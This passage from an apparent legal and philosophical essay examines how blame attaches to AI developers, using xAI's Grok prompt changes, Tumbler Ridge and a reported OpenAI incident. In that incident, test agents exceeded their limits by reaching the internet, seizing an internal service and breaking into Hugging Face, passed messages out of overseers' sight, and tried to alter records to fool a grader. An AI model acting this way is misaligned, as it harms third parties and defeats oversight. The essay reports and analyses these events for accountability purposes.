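McNeill's *Corporate crime and the senior manager test* reports criticism that the senior-manager rule could produce unfair or absurd results because it does not require the manager to have intended to benefit the company. A company can be guilty even when it is the victim of its manager's crime. If a head of testing sabotaged a model out of spite, the developer might be guilty of sabotaging itself, provided a court accepted that he was still acting within his authority. In this respect the rule is harsher than the American one, although it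 covers far fewer employees.

The rule also has a territorial limit, which matters because most large developers do their work in the United States. A company is not guilty if all the conduct took place outside the UK and the company would not have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. This protection is only partial because some UK offences apply to conduct abroad. It is uncertain how courts will interpret these rules. *Major changes to corporate criminal liability in the UK* (Clifford Chance, February 2026) noted that no publicised case had yet used the 2023 version and that nobody had tested the limits of "senior manager" or "scope of their authority".

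### Fault in the organisation itself

All the rules so far start with a person who did wrong and then ask whether that person was senior enough, or close enough to the company's business, to count as the company. Australia's federal Criminal Code also lets prosecutors prove fault in the way the company worked. An employee's conduct within the actual or apparent scope of the job counts as the company's conduct. For crimes that require intention, knowledge or recklessness, prosecutors must then show that the company authorised or permitted the offence, if only tacitly. They can do it in any of these ways:

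- The board intentionally, knowingly or recklessly committed the offence or allowed it.
- A "high managerial agent" did so, unless the company proves that it took proper care to prevent it.
- The company had a culture that directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to the breach.
- The company failed to create and maintain a culture that required people to obey the law.

The Code defines corporate culture as an attitude, policy, rule, course of conduct or practice within the company generally, or within the part of it where the offence took place. A developer's evaluation team could therefore have its own corporate culture, even if the legal department was careful.

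In the engineer's case, the evidence would include whether people had switched the filter off before, whether anyone objected, and whether the team could have met the deadline with it on. The Code also makes it relevant whether an employee reasonably expected a high managerial agent to approve. If everyone on the team knew that results by Friday mattered more than the filter, the developer could be guilty even though no manager gave an order. The culture provisions seem the best legal match for the complaint that a company has a culture of rushing, but prosecutors have seldom relied on them, and a culture is harder to prove in court than an email from a director.

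Britain uses a narrower version for deaths. Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, an organisation is guilty if the way it managed or organised its activities caused a death and was a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. Senior management's role must be a substantial element of the breach. Jurors may consider whether attitudes and accepted practices in the organisation encouraged safety failures or tolerance of them. Prosecutors don't have to prove that any one individual was guilty of manslaughter, but the senior management requirement brings back some of the bias in favour of large firms. The first company convicted, in 2011, was Cotswold Geotechnical Holdings, a small firm whose director ran the work himself.

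The result in the engineer's case also changes with her motive and with who else was involved:

| Rule | She acts alone, to meet the deadline | The head of testing tells her to | She acts alone, to harm the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability (civil) | Liable | Liable | Probably not liable |
| US federal criminal law | Guilty | Guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Directing mind (English common law) | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless the board gave him full control of testing | Not guilty |
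| UK senior-manager rule | Not guilty, unless her real influence makes her a senior manager | Guilty | Not guilty, with the same exception |
| Australian Criminal Code | Guilty if the culture tolerated it or did not require compliance | Probably guilty, unless the company proves proper care | Probably not guilty |
| UK corporate manslaughter, if a patient dies | Guilty only if senior management contributed substantially to a gross breach | More likely to be guilty | Unlikely to be guilty |

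### xAI and the "unauthorised" changes to Grok

The claim that an employee acted alone has come up publicly in two episodes at xAI, the developer that Elon Musk founded and that makes the chatbot Grok. Both involved Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user's question.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led engineering, wrote that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, and that this person had come from OpenAI and not yet "fully absorbed xAI's culture" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI reversed the change once users complained. Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved, and that the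 system was working as it should because users could see the prompts.

His account leaves it unclear which control failed. According to eWeek, he also said that code reviewers had missed the change. Either reviewers saw it and let it through, which would make "unauthorised" a doubtful description, or it went live before anyone had reviewed it properly. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* quotes Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asking whether people could really change the prompt without review. The public, rather than an internal control, caught the instruction after it was already in use.

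The second episode began at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. Grok started telling users on X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked about. In a statement reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the prompt that broke the company's policies and "core values". It said someone had circumvented the existing code review. The company said it would publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not alter the prompt without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems missed.

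xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they had got past the review. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI says unauthorized modification made Grok spout white genocide conspiracy* pointed out that the company implied an insider had done it without plainly saying so. (The phrase "rogue employee" came from Grok itself, which is not good evidence of anything.) An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) noted that the explanation came nearly two days after the change, and that Grok's answers had echoed views Musk often expresses.

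Neither episode obviously involved a crime or a civil wrong, so the rules of attribution apply only by analogy. On Babuschkin's account, the February change would be well within the scope of employment. The employee was doing a kind of work that xAI employed people to do, and eWeek quotes Babuschkin as saying that the employee had seen negative posts and "thought it would help". The case is therefore much closer to the bus driver's than to the Morrisons auditor's. Under the directing-mind test, the change would not count as xAI's act, provided Musk and the other leaders really had no part in it. The Australian provisions raise the more awkward question of whether the employee had reason to expect that the people in charge would be pleased. Adding an instruction to protect the owner's reputation might look helpful to a new recruit even if nobody asked for it.

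Nobody outside the company can apply most of the rules to the May incident, because the rules depend on who made the change and why. The answer would be different for a junior employee with a grudge, an engineer trying to please Musk, and a senior manager. A developer that says only that a change was "unauthorised" is asking outsiders to accept its conclusion without the facts needed to check it.

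A company can still be responsible for a change that really was unauthorised if its controls were weak. The company may not have decided to make the change, in which case, on French's view, the change was not the company's own act. But it did decide who could edit the live prompt, what review was compulsory and who was watching at three in the morning, and Pettit's condition of control applies to those decisions. If a skilled insider defeats barriers that a reasonable developer would have thought adequate, the company has a good excuse. In the Morrisons case, for example, the trial judge found no failure by the company itself that had caused the leak. If the only barrier is a rule that people can ignore under pressure, as in the engineer's case, the company has chosen to depend on everyone obeying it.

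Previous warnings weaken the excuse further. In February, xAI could perhaps say that it had not expected an employee to act this way. By May, it had known for three months that someone could put a political instruction into Grok without proper approval, and its promise that employees would no longer be able to skip review implies that until then they still could. The May change is therefore hard to call bad luck, and xAI deserves blame for leaving it possible, though whoever made the change may also deserve blame.

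The new measures were sensible, though they covered only part of the problem. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests in April in which Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. That suggests the company may have been steering the model by other means, such as further training, which a published prompt would not reveal. There is less evidence about the company's culture. Mullick's *Former xAI engineer alleges he was fired after raising Grok safety concerns* (2026) reports a claim that would matter a good deal under a rule like Australia's, but it comes from one former employee and is untested.

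In July 2025, less than two months after xAI promised the new controls, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI apologised and traced the behavior to a code update that restored old instructions, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The update was live for 16 hours, which suggests that monitoring was weak. This time xAI blamed the code, not an employee. If the update went through the normal release process, it was the company's own act under almost any theory, and better protection against employees acting alone would not have stopped it.

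## What a company knows when its staff each know a part

Whether a company deserves blame for an act usually depends on what it knew, or at least could have foreseen, as well as on whether the act can be attributed to it. Knowledge is often harder to attribute to a company than an act. For example, one person can switch off a safeguard, while several teams may each hold part of the information that shows why doing so is dangerous.

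In a variation of the hospital example, the engineer knows that the network filter is off but thinks the model she is testing is harmless. A researcher on another team, who has never spoken to her, has watched the same model attack every computer it could reach, but he thinks the filter is always on. After the agents wipe the hospital's booking system, the hospital claims that the developer knew it was running a dangerous model without a filter.

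### Whose knowledge counts, and whether it adds up

English criminal law traditionally attributes to a company only what its directing mind knows, so the developer would know neither fact here, even if the engineer had known both. Under American agency law, which is much broader, a company generally has notice of a fact if an employee knows it and it matters to that employee's duties. Under this rule the developer knows that the filter is off and that the model is dangerous, but it doesn't follow that it knows both things about the same test.

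American courts already let one employee's knowledge combine with another's act. In *Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River* (2003), a contractor had falsely certified to the government that it had no conflict of interest. The appeals court held that the company knew the certificate was false because one employee knew the facts that made it false, although nothing showed that this employee had heard of the certificate (Crowell & Moring, *Fourth Circuit Interprets Corporate Knowledge And Materiality Under FCA*, 2004). Some courts are stricter in securities cases. In *Mizzaro v. Home Depot* (2008), cited by Gibson Dunn (2011), another appeals court required the person who made a false statement to have had a guilty state of mind.

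*United States v. Bank of New England* (1987) went further than *Harrison* later did. A customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than that amount. Federal law required the bank to report cash transactions above $10,000, but it did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule, a second another part and a third the rest, the bank knew the whole rule. The jury convicted the bank, and the First Circuit upheld the conviction. It reasoned that companies compartmentalise knowledge and, without such an instruction, could escape liability by doing so.

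Lawyers disagree about how much the case establishes. A commentary in Mondaq (2010) argues that the court didn't need to combine what different employees knew, because a single bank manager knew enough to make the bank liable. If so, the passage about combining employees' knowledge is not binding on later courts.

The most thorough rejection came from the D.C. Circuit (2010), in a case about the contractor SAIC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had hired SAIC to advise on recycling radioactively contaminated materials, on condition that it avoid conflicts of interest and disclose any that arose. SAIC was also working for companies with a stake in such recycling. The National Law Review notes that SAIC's computerised system for finding conflicts didn't include all its business relationships, and that the Commission eventually heard about the other work from a member of the public. The trial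 judge told jurors to treat the knowledge of all SAIC's staff as "one collective pool of information". The jurors found that SAIC had knowingly made false claims, and awarded damages of almost $2 million, which the court tripled.

The D.C. Circuit set that verdict aside because the instruction let jurors find that SAIC knew its claims were false even if no individual had known about both the contract and the conflicting work, and even if the company had taken reasonable steps to look for conflicts. The court called this "negligence or mistake by another name". It also distinguished *Bank of New England*, where proof of unlawful intent had depended on particular employees. SAIC did not win outright, since there was evidence that some individuals knew enough. Back in the trial court, the judge in *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* found that the facts about the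 company's knowledge were still in dispute.

The D.C. Circuit's view also seems right about blame. In the discursive dilemma, the committee forms its view by voting and then acts on it, but nothing like a vote happens between the engineer and the researcher. Nobody at the developer put the two facts together, so the combination can't have been among the company's reasons for anything. Defenders of adding up can reply that the developer chose to divide the work and profits from doing so. That is a good reason to hold the developer responsible for failing to connect the facts, but it hardly shows that the developer had connected them.

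### Wilful blindness and what a company should have known

Companies can also avoid knowledge on purpose. In American law, a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoid confirming it. A head of testing would be wilfully blind if he suspected that engineers were switching off the filter and told them never to mention it in writing. The law commonly treats wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge because the person chose to remain ignorant.

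The statute in the SAIC case, the False Claims Act, covers "deliberate ignorance" and "reckless disregard" of the truth, the latter of which courts have compared to an extreme form of gross negligence. According to the D.C. Circuit, Congress wanted to reach the "ostrich-like" conduct of officers who insulate themselves from what their subordinates are doing. If a developer's reporting lines keep warnings from anyone who could act on them, a court may conclude that the developer was reckless or preferred not to know. But the claimant has to prove that, and a simple failure of communication isn't enough.

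The least demanding standard is what the company should have known. It is met if a reasonable developer would have found out, even if nobody at the company knew or suspected anything. In the example, it depends on whether a reasonable developer would have made the researcher's results available to everyone about to test that model. Showing that the company should have known is normally enough for a negligence claim, but not for a crime that requires knowledge.

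Some facts are so central to a business that it is hard to believe the company didn't know them. Gibson Dunn describes a "core-operations inference" in the Ninth Circuit, which lets a court in a securities case attribute knowledge of facts critical to a company's main operations. For an AI developer, such facts may include whether its agents stay inside their test environments, though the inference comes from a different kind of case.

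### What OpenAI's staff knew between May and July 2026

Most of what outsiders know about the Hugging Face incident comes from two reports published on 26 August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical report. The other is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom are from METR and one from Redwood Research. The second report covers what the agents did, so the public depends almost entirely on OpenAI for information about what the staff knew.

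According to OpenAI, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on 12 May, on an internal software service that wasn't intended for messaging. Around 26 May, "an internal team" saw an agent using this message board, as well as instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI doesn't name the team or say whom it told. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated run created files on Hugging Face using other people's credentials. OpenAI doesn't say that anyone noticed this at the time.

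On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders found agents in a cyber evaluation using the same internal service as a message board and as a route to other systems. On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to be stopped, but the report does not give their reasons. The agents had gained administrator-level control of the service the day before, but responders seem not to have discovered this until July.

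The service failed late on 4 July under the volume of the agents' activity. On 5 July another alert led responders to evidence of the takeover. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and put a rebuilt version online with the known weaknesses blocked. On 6 July it told the software's maker about the flaw. Responders had linked the message board to the evaluation about a week earlier, but the board and its significance were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI's account of the restart does not name the person or team that approved it.

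Agents reached the internet again early on 8 July and set up a new message board that day. Wijk and colleagues found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main board between then and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. Agents ran code on 41 machines or processes ("workers") in Hugging Face's live data service and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's report does not mention any employee noticing while this was happening.

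Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer and asked whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 19 July a security alert about OpenAI's own systems led its responders to another cyber evaluation, and they began stopping the active runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials after the attack, which was how OpenAI discovered its own role. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible and blocked the evaluation from running anywhere.

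The remaining shutdowns took nine days. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the internal research models had ended. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model involved and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more version from the same family, which it had missed.

In *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, a Tech Policy Press article, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) present these events as 64 days of operational failures and argue for holding the company to account. Their dates match OpenAI's, but they put the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages under the alert of 27 June, when those figures describe 8 to 13 July. The staff on call in June may have been looking at something much smaller. Their timeline also leaves out the stops of 19 and 20 July, which makes the response look slower than it was. They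 describe the June alert as "overridden", which goes too far, since responders did investigate it. These mistakes do not undermine their main point that calling the agents "rogue" can distract investigators from managers' decisions.

Wijk and colleagues' work is good evidence of how many agents took part, but not of what any manager understood on 7 July, because establishing who knew what was not their task. OpenAI set their review period as 26 June to 13 July, and virtually all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. Their scope excluded the May sightings, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of its investigation and planned repairs. They had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims.

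### How the theories divide over the same dates

The claim that "OpenAI knew" is ambiguous until someone specifies the fact. A nonprofit's lawsuit, for example, alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The table applies each theory to three facts, using the public evidence.

| Theory | Agents were using the internet without permission | Restarting on 7 July endangered other companies | Agents had broken into Hugging Face |
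|---|---|---|---|
| An employee responsible for the matter knew | About 26 May | No evidence that any one person knew | 20 July |
| A director or equivalent knew | No evidence before 19 July | No evidence | 20 July or soon after |
| Staff knew the parts between them | About 26 May | Arguably by 5 July | 20 July |
| Someone was wilfully blind | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| OpenAI should have known | By 26 May at the latest | Probably yes | During the intrusion, if reasonable monitoring would have caught it |

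The theories differ most over the restart. By 5 July, one group at OpenAI had seen an agent use the internet without permission, another had seen agents in a cyber evaluation use a shared message board, and a third had found that agents could take over an internal system. Together these observations come close to a warning that agents in the next evaluation might cooperate to attack someone outside. A jury given the *Bank of New England* instruction could find that OpenAI knew this. The groups may have overlapped, however. If one responder worked on both the June alert and the July takeover, she knew much of this herself, and the finding would depend less on combining what different people knew.

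Even so, adding together what each employee knows produces only a set of facts, and someone still has to infer the danger from them. Three people can together hold all the evidence for a conclusion that nobody has drawn. In that case, the instruction would make a disorganised company look callous. A developer that fails to connect three warnings deserves less blame than one that understands the danger and restarts the test anyway.

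The case for wilful blindness is weak. OpenAI investigated the alerts, reported the flaw to the software's maker and rebuilt the service. Its question to Hugging Face on 17 July suggests it did not know that its own agents were involved. Recklessness is more plausible, because the staff on call in June knew that agents were misusing an internal system and still let the evaluation continue. A finding of recklessness would depend on why they thought that was safe.

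It is much easier to argue that OpenAI should have known the restart was dangerous. It was running a cyber evaluation with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and agents had already taken over an internal service. A careful developer would have found out what else the agents had been doing there before running the test again, and OpenAI's staff already knew part of the answer. In OpenAI's favour, it had closed the routes it knew about, and the rebuilt service rejected three early attempts to reach outside addresses.

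OpenAI accepts that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. This does not admit negligence, which a court would judge by what OpenAI could have known at the time. The changes OpenAI lists are stronger evidence on that question. It already had an incident response plan for AI safety, and is now adding rules on when staff must pass a warning upwards, which teams must take part and who can stop a test. OpenAI could have written these rules without knowing what the agents would do in July, and a developer running tests of this kind could reasonably have had them by June.

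There is no sign that any employee knew any part of the intrusion during the days it was happening, so combining what staff knew cannot show that OpenAI knew about it then. Blame for those days has to rest on what OpenAI should have known or on the earlier decision to restart. The report says that the monitoring OpenAI has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach, and that guardrails OpenAI uses in its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe. If those guardrails were available in early July, OpenAI already had a form of detection that it was not using while it tested how well its agents could attack.

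The shutdowns are a smaller example of why adding up what each employee knows is misleading. On 23 July OpenAI's responders thought they had shut down every version of the research models, but one was still receiving a little traffic. Presumably someone knew that it was running. The adding-up theory implies that OpenAI knew this too, even while its responders believed the opposite. It is more natural to say that OpenAI missed one. OpenAI had actual knowledge of the main facts from 20 July, so any complaint about the remaining delay is about how quickly it acted.

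### The Tumbler Ridge account

In an earlier case, OpenAI's staff had the important facts in front of them together. The dispute is over what they concluded and who made the decision.

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over conversations about gun violence. According to The Next Web (2026), about a dozen employees reviewed the conversations and some recommended contacting the Canadian police. OpenAI closed the account but did not tell the police. The Decoder reports that a spokesperson later said the activity had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI says it did not know about until after the shooting.

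News reports differ on who decided not to alert law enforcement. The Decoder and The Next Web attribute the decision to the company's management or leadership. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, says the dozen employees debated the matter and decided themselves. Altman apologised to the town in April because "we did not alert law enforcement", but "we" could refer to either group.

The victims' lawyers give a more specific account. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports on thirty complaints filed on 2 September by people who were at the school. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended telling the police. They allege that Chris Lehane's public relations and policy team then overruled the investigators, and that Altman ratified the decision. The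 complaint makes the claim about Lehane and Altman "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiffs believe it but do not claim to know it first-hand.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the original decision. He also denied that political or public-relations factors played a role, and said that the investigators and the legal department report to him. His statements to Bond do not identify who made the decision.

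OpenAI knew what the user had written because its reviewers had read it as part of their jobs, so there is no need to combine what different employees knew. It is harder to say whether OpenAI knew that she was dangerous. If the investigators judged the threat credible, the company had to consider their judgement as evidence, but it could still disagree. Otherwise, any employee's belief could count as the company's knowledge, even when employees disagreed about the danger. On French's and Pettit's accounts, OpenAI's view was the one its procedure for such cases produced.

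It therefore matters who made the decision. If executives accepted that the threat was credible and kept quiet to protect the company's image, OpenAI knew of a serious risk and disregarded it for a bad reason. If the people who normally decide such cases applied the threshold honestly, the complaint is that they misjudged the case or that the threshold was wrong. A threshold that requires an imminent risk may exclude someone who is planning an attack for a later date. The company could then be at fault for the threshold, and the reviewers would be much less to blame.

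The second account raises the question of what OpenAI should have known. Once OpenAI closed the first account, it could no longer monitor the user through it, and a person just banned for violent content had an obvious reason to come back under another name. OpenAI said after the shooting that it had improved its detection of people who repeatedly break its rules. This suggests that better detection had been possible, though it doesn't prove that the earlier detection was negligent.

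More of the evidence may soon be public. OpenAI is challenging in court an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). But Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret* reports that an American judge has ordered the release of the ChatGPT logs, and of court filings without most of the redactions OpenAI wanted, on 8 December 2026. The logs should show what the reviewers could have read in June 2025, but they are less likely to show who overruled whom.

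## Who answers for an AI system that acts without instruction

The rules for attributing acts and knowledge to a company start from what a person did or knew. In the Hugging Face break-in, as far as the public evidence shows, no employee told the agents to attack or knew about the attack while it was happening. Some philosophers think such cases leave a responsibility gap, where a harm seems to call for blame but no person or organisation meets the conditions for it. Lawyers face a more practical problem, because a victim needs a defendant with a legal duty to pay, and nobody can sue an AI agent.

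### The argument for a responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias named the problem in "The Responsibility Gap" (2004). Together with a step that Robert Sparrow developed in "Killer Robots" (2007), the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A party deserves blame for an outcome only if it had enough control over what happened and could have foreseen it.

2. The people who build or use a learning system cannot fully control or predict what it will do.

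3. They therefore do not deserve blame for harm that results from what the system has learned to do.

4. The system does not deserve blame either, because it is not the kind of thing that can.

5. So nobody deserves blame.

Matthias supports the second step by comparing two ways of making software. A programmer who writes every rule can in principle work out from the code what the program will do. Someone who trains a neural network supplies examples and a goal, and the network stores what it learns as numbers that nobody can read as rules. If the machine keeps learning while in use, its behaviour also depends on inputs its maker never saw. Matthias thought society must either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept the responsibility gap.

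Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose wrong targets, and an autonomous machine can by design make choices they did not foresee. The commanding officer sent it out but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death.

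OpenAI's agents fit the second step fairly well. OpenAI gave them a hacking test, and they broke into another company's servers to try to get a high score. KQED points out that the agents were told to hack, but not to break into another company.

### Developers choose the conditions of risk

The third step does not follow from the second. A party is normally at fault for a harm only if it could foresee that kind of harm, but it does not have to foresee how the harm will happen. A farmer who leaves a gate open cannot know which neighbour's crops his bull will trample, but he is still to blame for the damage. Similarly, a developer that cannot predict an agent's next action may still know that an agent trained to attack computers might attack the wrong ones.

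The developer also controls the conditions in which the agent acts. Before the break-in, people at OpenAI made several decisions that they could have made differently. They chose to weaken the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks, and they decided how to separate the models from the internet, what monitoring to use, and which tests to set. According to *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work* (Lopez, 2026), those tests were often impossible to pass. An agent rewarded for passing an impossible test has an obvious reason to cheat.

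Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a related reply to Sparrow in "Just War and Robots' Killings" (2016). They argue that what matters most about autonomous weapons is whether they redistribute risk fairly, and that the public has a duty to regulate how companies design them. The same approach suits AI testing. Nobody had set the level of protection that OpenAI's hacking test needed. If a regulator had, people could ask whether OpenAI had met it without having to decide whether anyone controlled a particular agent.

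Another reply is that an organisation can be at fault when no individual is. If nobody at OpenAI had the job of comparing its teams' warnings before the tests resumed on 7 July, perhaps no employee deserves much blame, but under Pettit's conditions OpenAI can be blamed for leaving that job unassigned. Matthias and Sparrow look for individual makers and users, so they overlook this possibility.

These replies do not help when a developer has taken every reasonable precaution and its agent still does something harmful. Hasnas would call this a misfortune that is nobody's fault, and he may be right. But the developer created the risk for its own purposes, and the victim had no say in it. That seems a good reason to make the developer compensate the victim, even if the developer does not deserve blame.

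### What a victim has to prove

The law does not yet reliably hold developers responsible for AI systems that act without instruction. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?* (July 2026), the law professor Gabriel Weil compares the AI agents involved with a human employee. If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal exercise, OpenAI would be vicariously liable. But an AI agent is not an employee and cannot commit a legal wrong. It has no duties under negligence law, and the main federal hacking statute covers those who "intentionally" access a computer without authorisation, which Weil reads as language for humans. There is therefore no wrong by the agent for which OpenAI could be vicariously liable.

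English law has the same difficulty. A commentary in Mondaq notes that the Computer Misuse Act 1990 applies to a "person", which an AI system is not. Prosecutors could still charge the company for its own conduct, but in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed in the United States. He says the company would have to be at least reckless, which he explains as being "substantially certain" that the crime would happen and going ahead anyway. That is stricter than the usual American definition of recklessness, which is consciously disregarding a serious risk. Even under the usual definition, prosecutors would need evidence of what someone at OpenAI thought.

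This leaves negligence, which in practice means that Hugging Face would have to prove the following about OpenAI.

**Duty of care.** Companies generally owe strangers a duty not to carelessly injure them or damage their property. Courts are much less willing to compensate a purely financial loss. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's Supreme Court refused to let local businesses claim in negligence for income they lost because of a huge gas leak. Hugging Face could answer that its loss was not purely financial, because the agents entered and altered its own systems.

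To prove breach, Hugging Face would have to show what a reasonable developer does when testing a dangerous model, and that OpenAI did less. Weil considers this the main obstacle. There is no settled standard, developers themselves cannot verify whether a model is aligned (will pursue the goals they intend), and OpenAI has most of the evidence. Weil thinks Hugging Face's best argument is that OpenAI relaxed the models' safeguards. But OpenAI could reply that it needed to do so to find out how dangerous the models were.

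Weil wrote before the reports of 26 August, which gave Hugging Face a better argument. OpenAI resumed its tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service, and it can hardly say that this was necessary to measure the models' abilities. OpenAI responded to a later lawsuit by saying that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That would help OpenAI if other developers took similar precautions, but common practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tugboats unseaworthy because they lacked working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

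To prove causation, Hugging Face must show that reasonable precautions would probably have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has made this easier by saying that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day earlier. OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face was careless too, since the agents used leaked credentials and a malicious dataset that Hugging Face's servers processed. In California, such carelessness would normally reduce the compensation without defeating the claim.

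Opinions differ most on **foreseeability**. The Straits Times describes the escape as something the developers had not anticipated, and the Mondaq commentary asks whether the harm was unforeseeable the first time. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general calls it "entirely foreseeable". He seems closer to the truth, because OpenAI had isolated the tests from the internet, and the obvious reason to do so is that the agents might attack someone. OpenAI can say that it foresaw the danger and took a sensible precaution, but then the dispute is about breach. Later defendants will find it harder to claim surprise. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and Calo says that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen".

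In other ways, Hugging Face would be an unusually well-placed claimant. As Weil notes, the defendant has identified itself, has published its decision to weaken the safeguards, and can afford to pay. A future victim may not know which company's agents attacked it. Even so, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that his company would not take legal action for now.

### Treating the agent as an employee

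One remedy would be to judge an AI agent's conduct as if it were a human employee's and hold the developer vicariously liable. Weil illustrates the idea with a nightclub, which is liable if its bouncer is too rough at the door and breaks a customer's arm, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil thinks OpenAI would probably be liable under this approach, because its agents were pursuing the high score it had asked for, though by unlawful means.

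He also explains the main objection, which is that the developer would probably not have to pay if an agent caused harm while pursuing a goal that it picked up in training and that nobody intended. Such an agent resembles the bouncer attacking his rival. The developer would therefore be liable for agents that do their jobs badly, but not for agents whose goals are most at odds with its own. This seems wrong, because the developer's training produces the agent's goals, whereas a nightclub does not create its bouncer's jealousy. Courts could avoid the problem by holding the developer liable for whatever the agent does while running on its systems, but this would no longer be the ordinary rule for employees.

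Courts would also have to decide what an agent was trying to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI probably meant that it had not wanted the agents to do this, but under an employee rule its lawyers could use the same words to argue that the agents had abandoned their jobs. Lopez reports that the agents also tried to alter their own records to fool the automated grader. Courts might disagree about whether that was part of seeking a high score or sabotage of the test.

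### Strict liability on the model of wild animals

Weil prefers strict liability, which American law already applies to some activities that stay dangerous even when people take reasonable care, such as blasting, crop dusting and keeping wild animals. If a tiger escapes and injures someone, its keeper must pay, however strong the cage was. Weil argues that developing the most advanced AI models belongs in this category. He points out that the break-in happened even though OpenAI had a written rule against such conduct, had trained its models to follow the rule, and had isolated the test.

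The August reports weaken that argument. If a careful developer would not have restarted the tests on 7 July, the break-in mainly shows what can happen when precautions are poor, and ordinary negligence law can deal with that. Several developers' models have got out of tests, which is better evidence for Weil's view because it suggests that the danger does not come from a single company's mistakes. It is still not conclusive, since the developers may all have been careless.

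Existing strict liability also mostly covers physical harm. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* treats an activity as abnormally dangerous if it is uncommon and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care. An agent that shut down a hospital might meet that description. The agent that copied files from Hugging Face did not cause physical harm, so holding someone strictly liable for it would require a court to extend the rule or a legislature to write a new one.

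Critics could also object that strict liability would discourage safety tests. A company that tests a dangerous agent risks being liable if the agent escapes. If the company releases the agent untested, it is still liable for any harm, but victims may find it hard to trace the harm to the company. The incentive to test would remain, though it might be weaker than Weil hopes. Another objection is that much of the benefit of AI research goes to people other than the developer, so making the developer bear all the costs of accidents may lead it to do less useful work than society would want. The law professor Matthew Tokson told The Straits Times that some people would rather ask whether the company was negligent or the event was an unavoidable accident.

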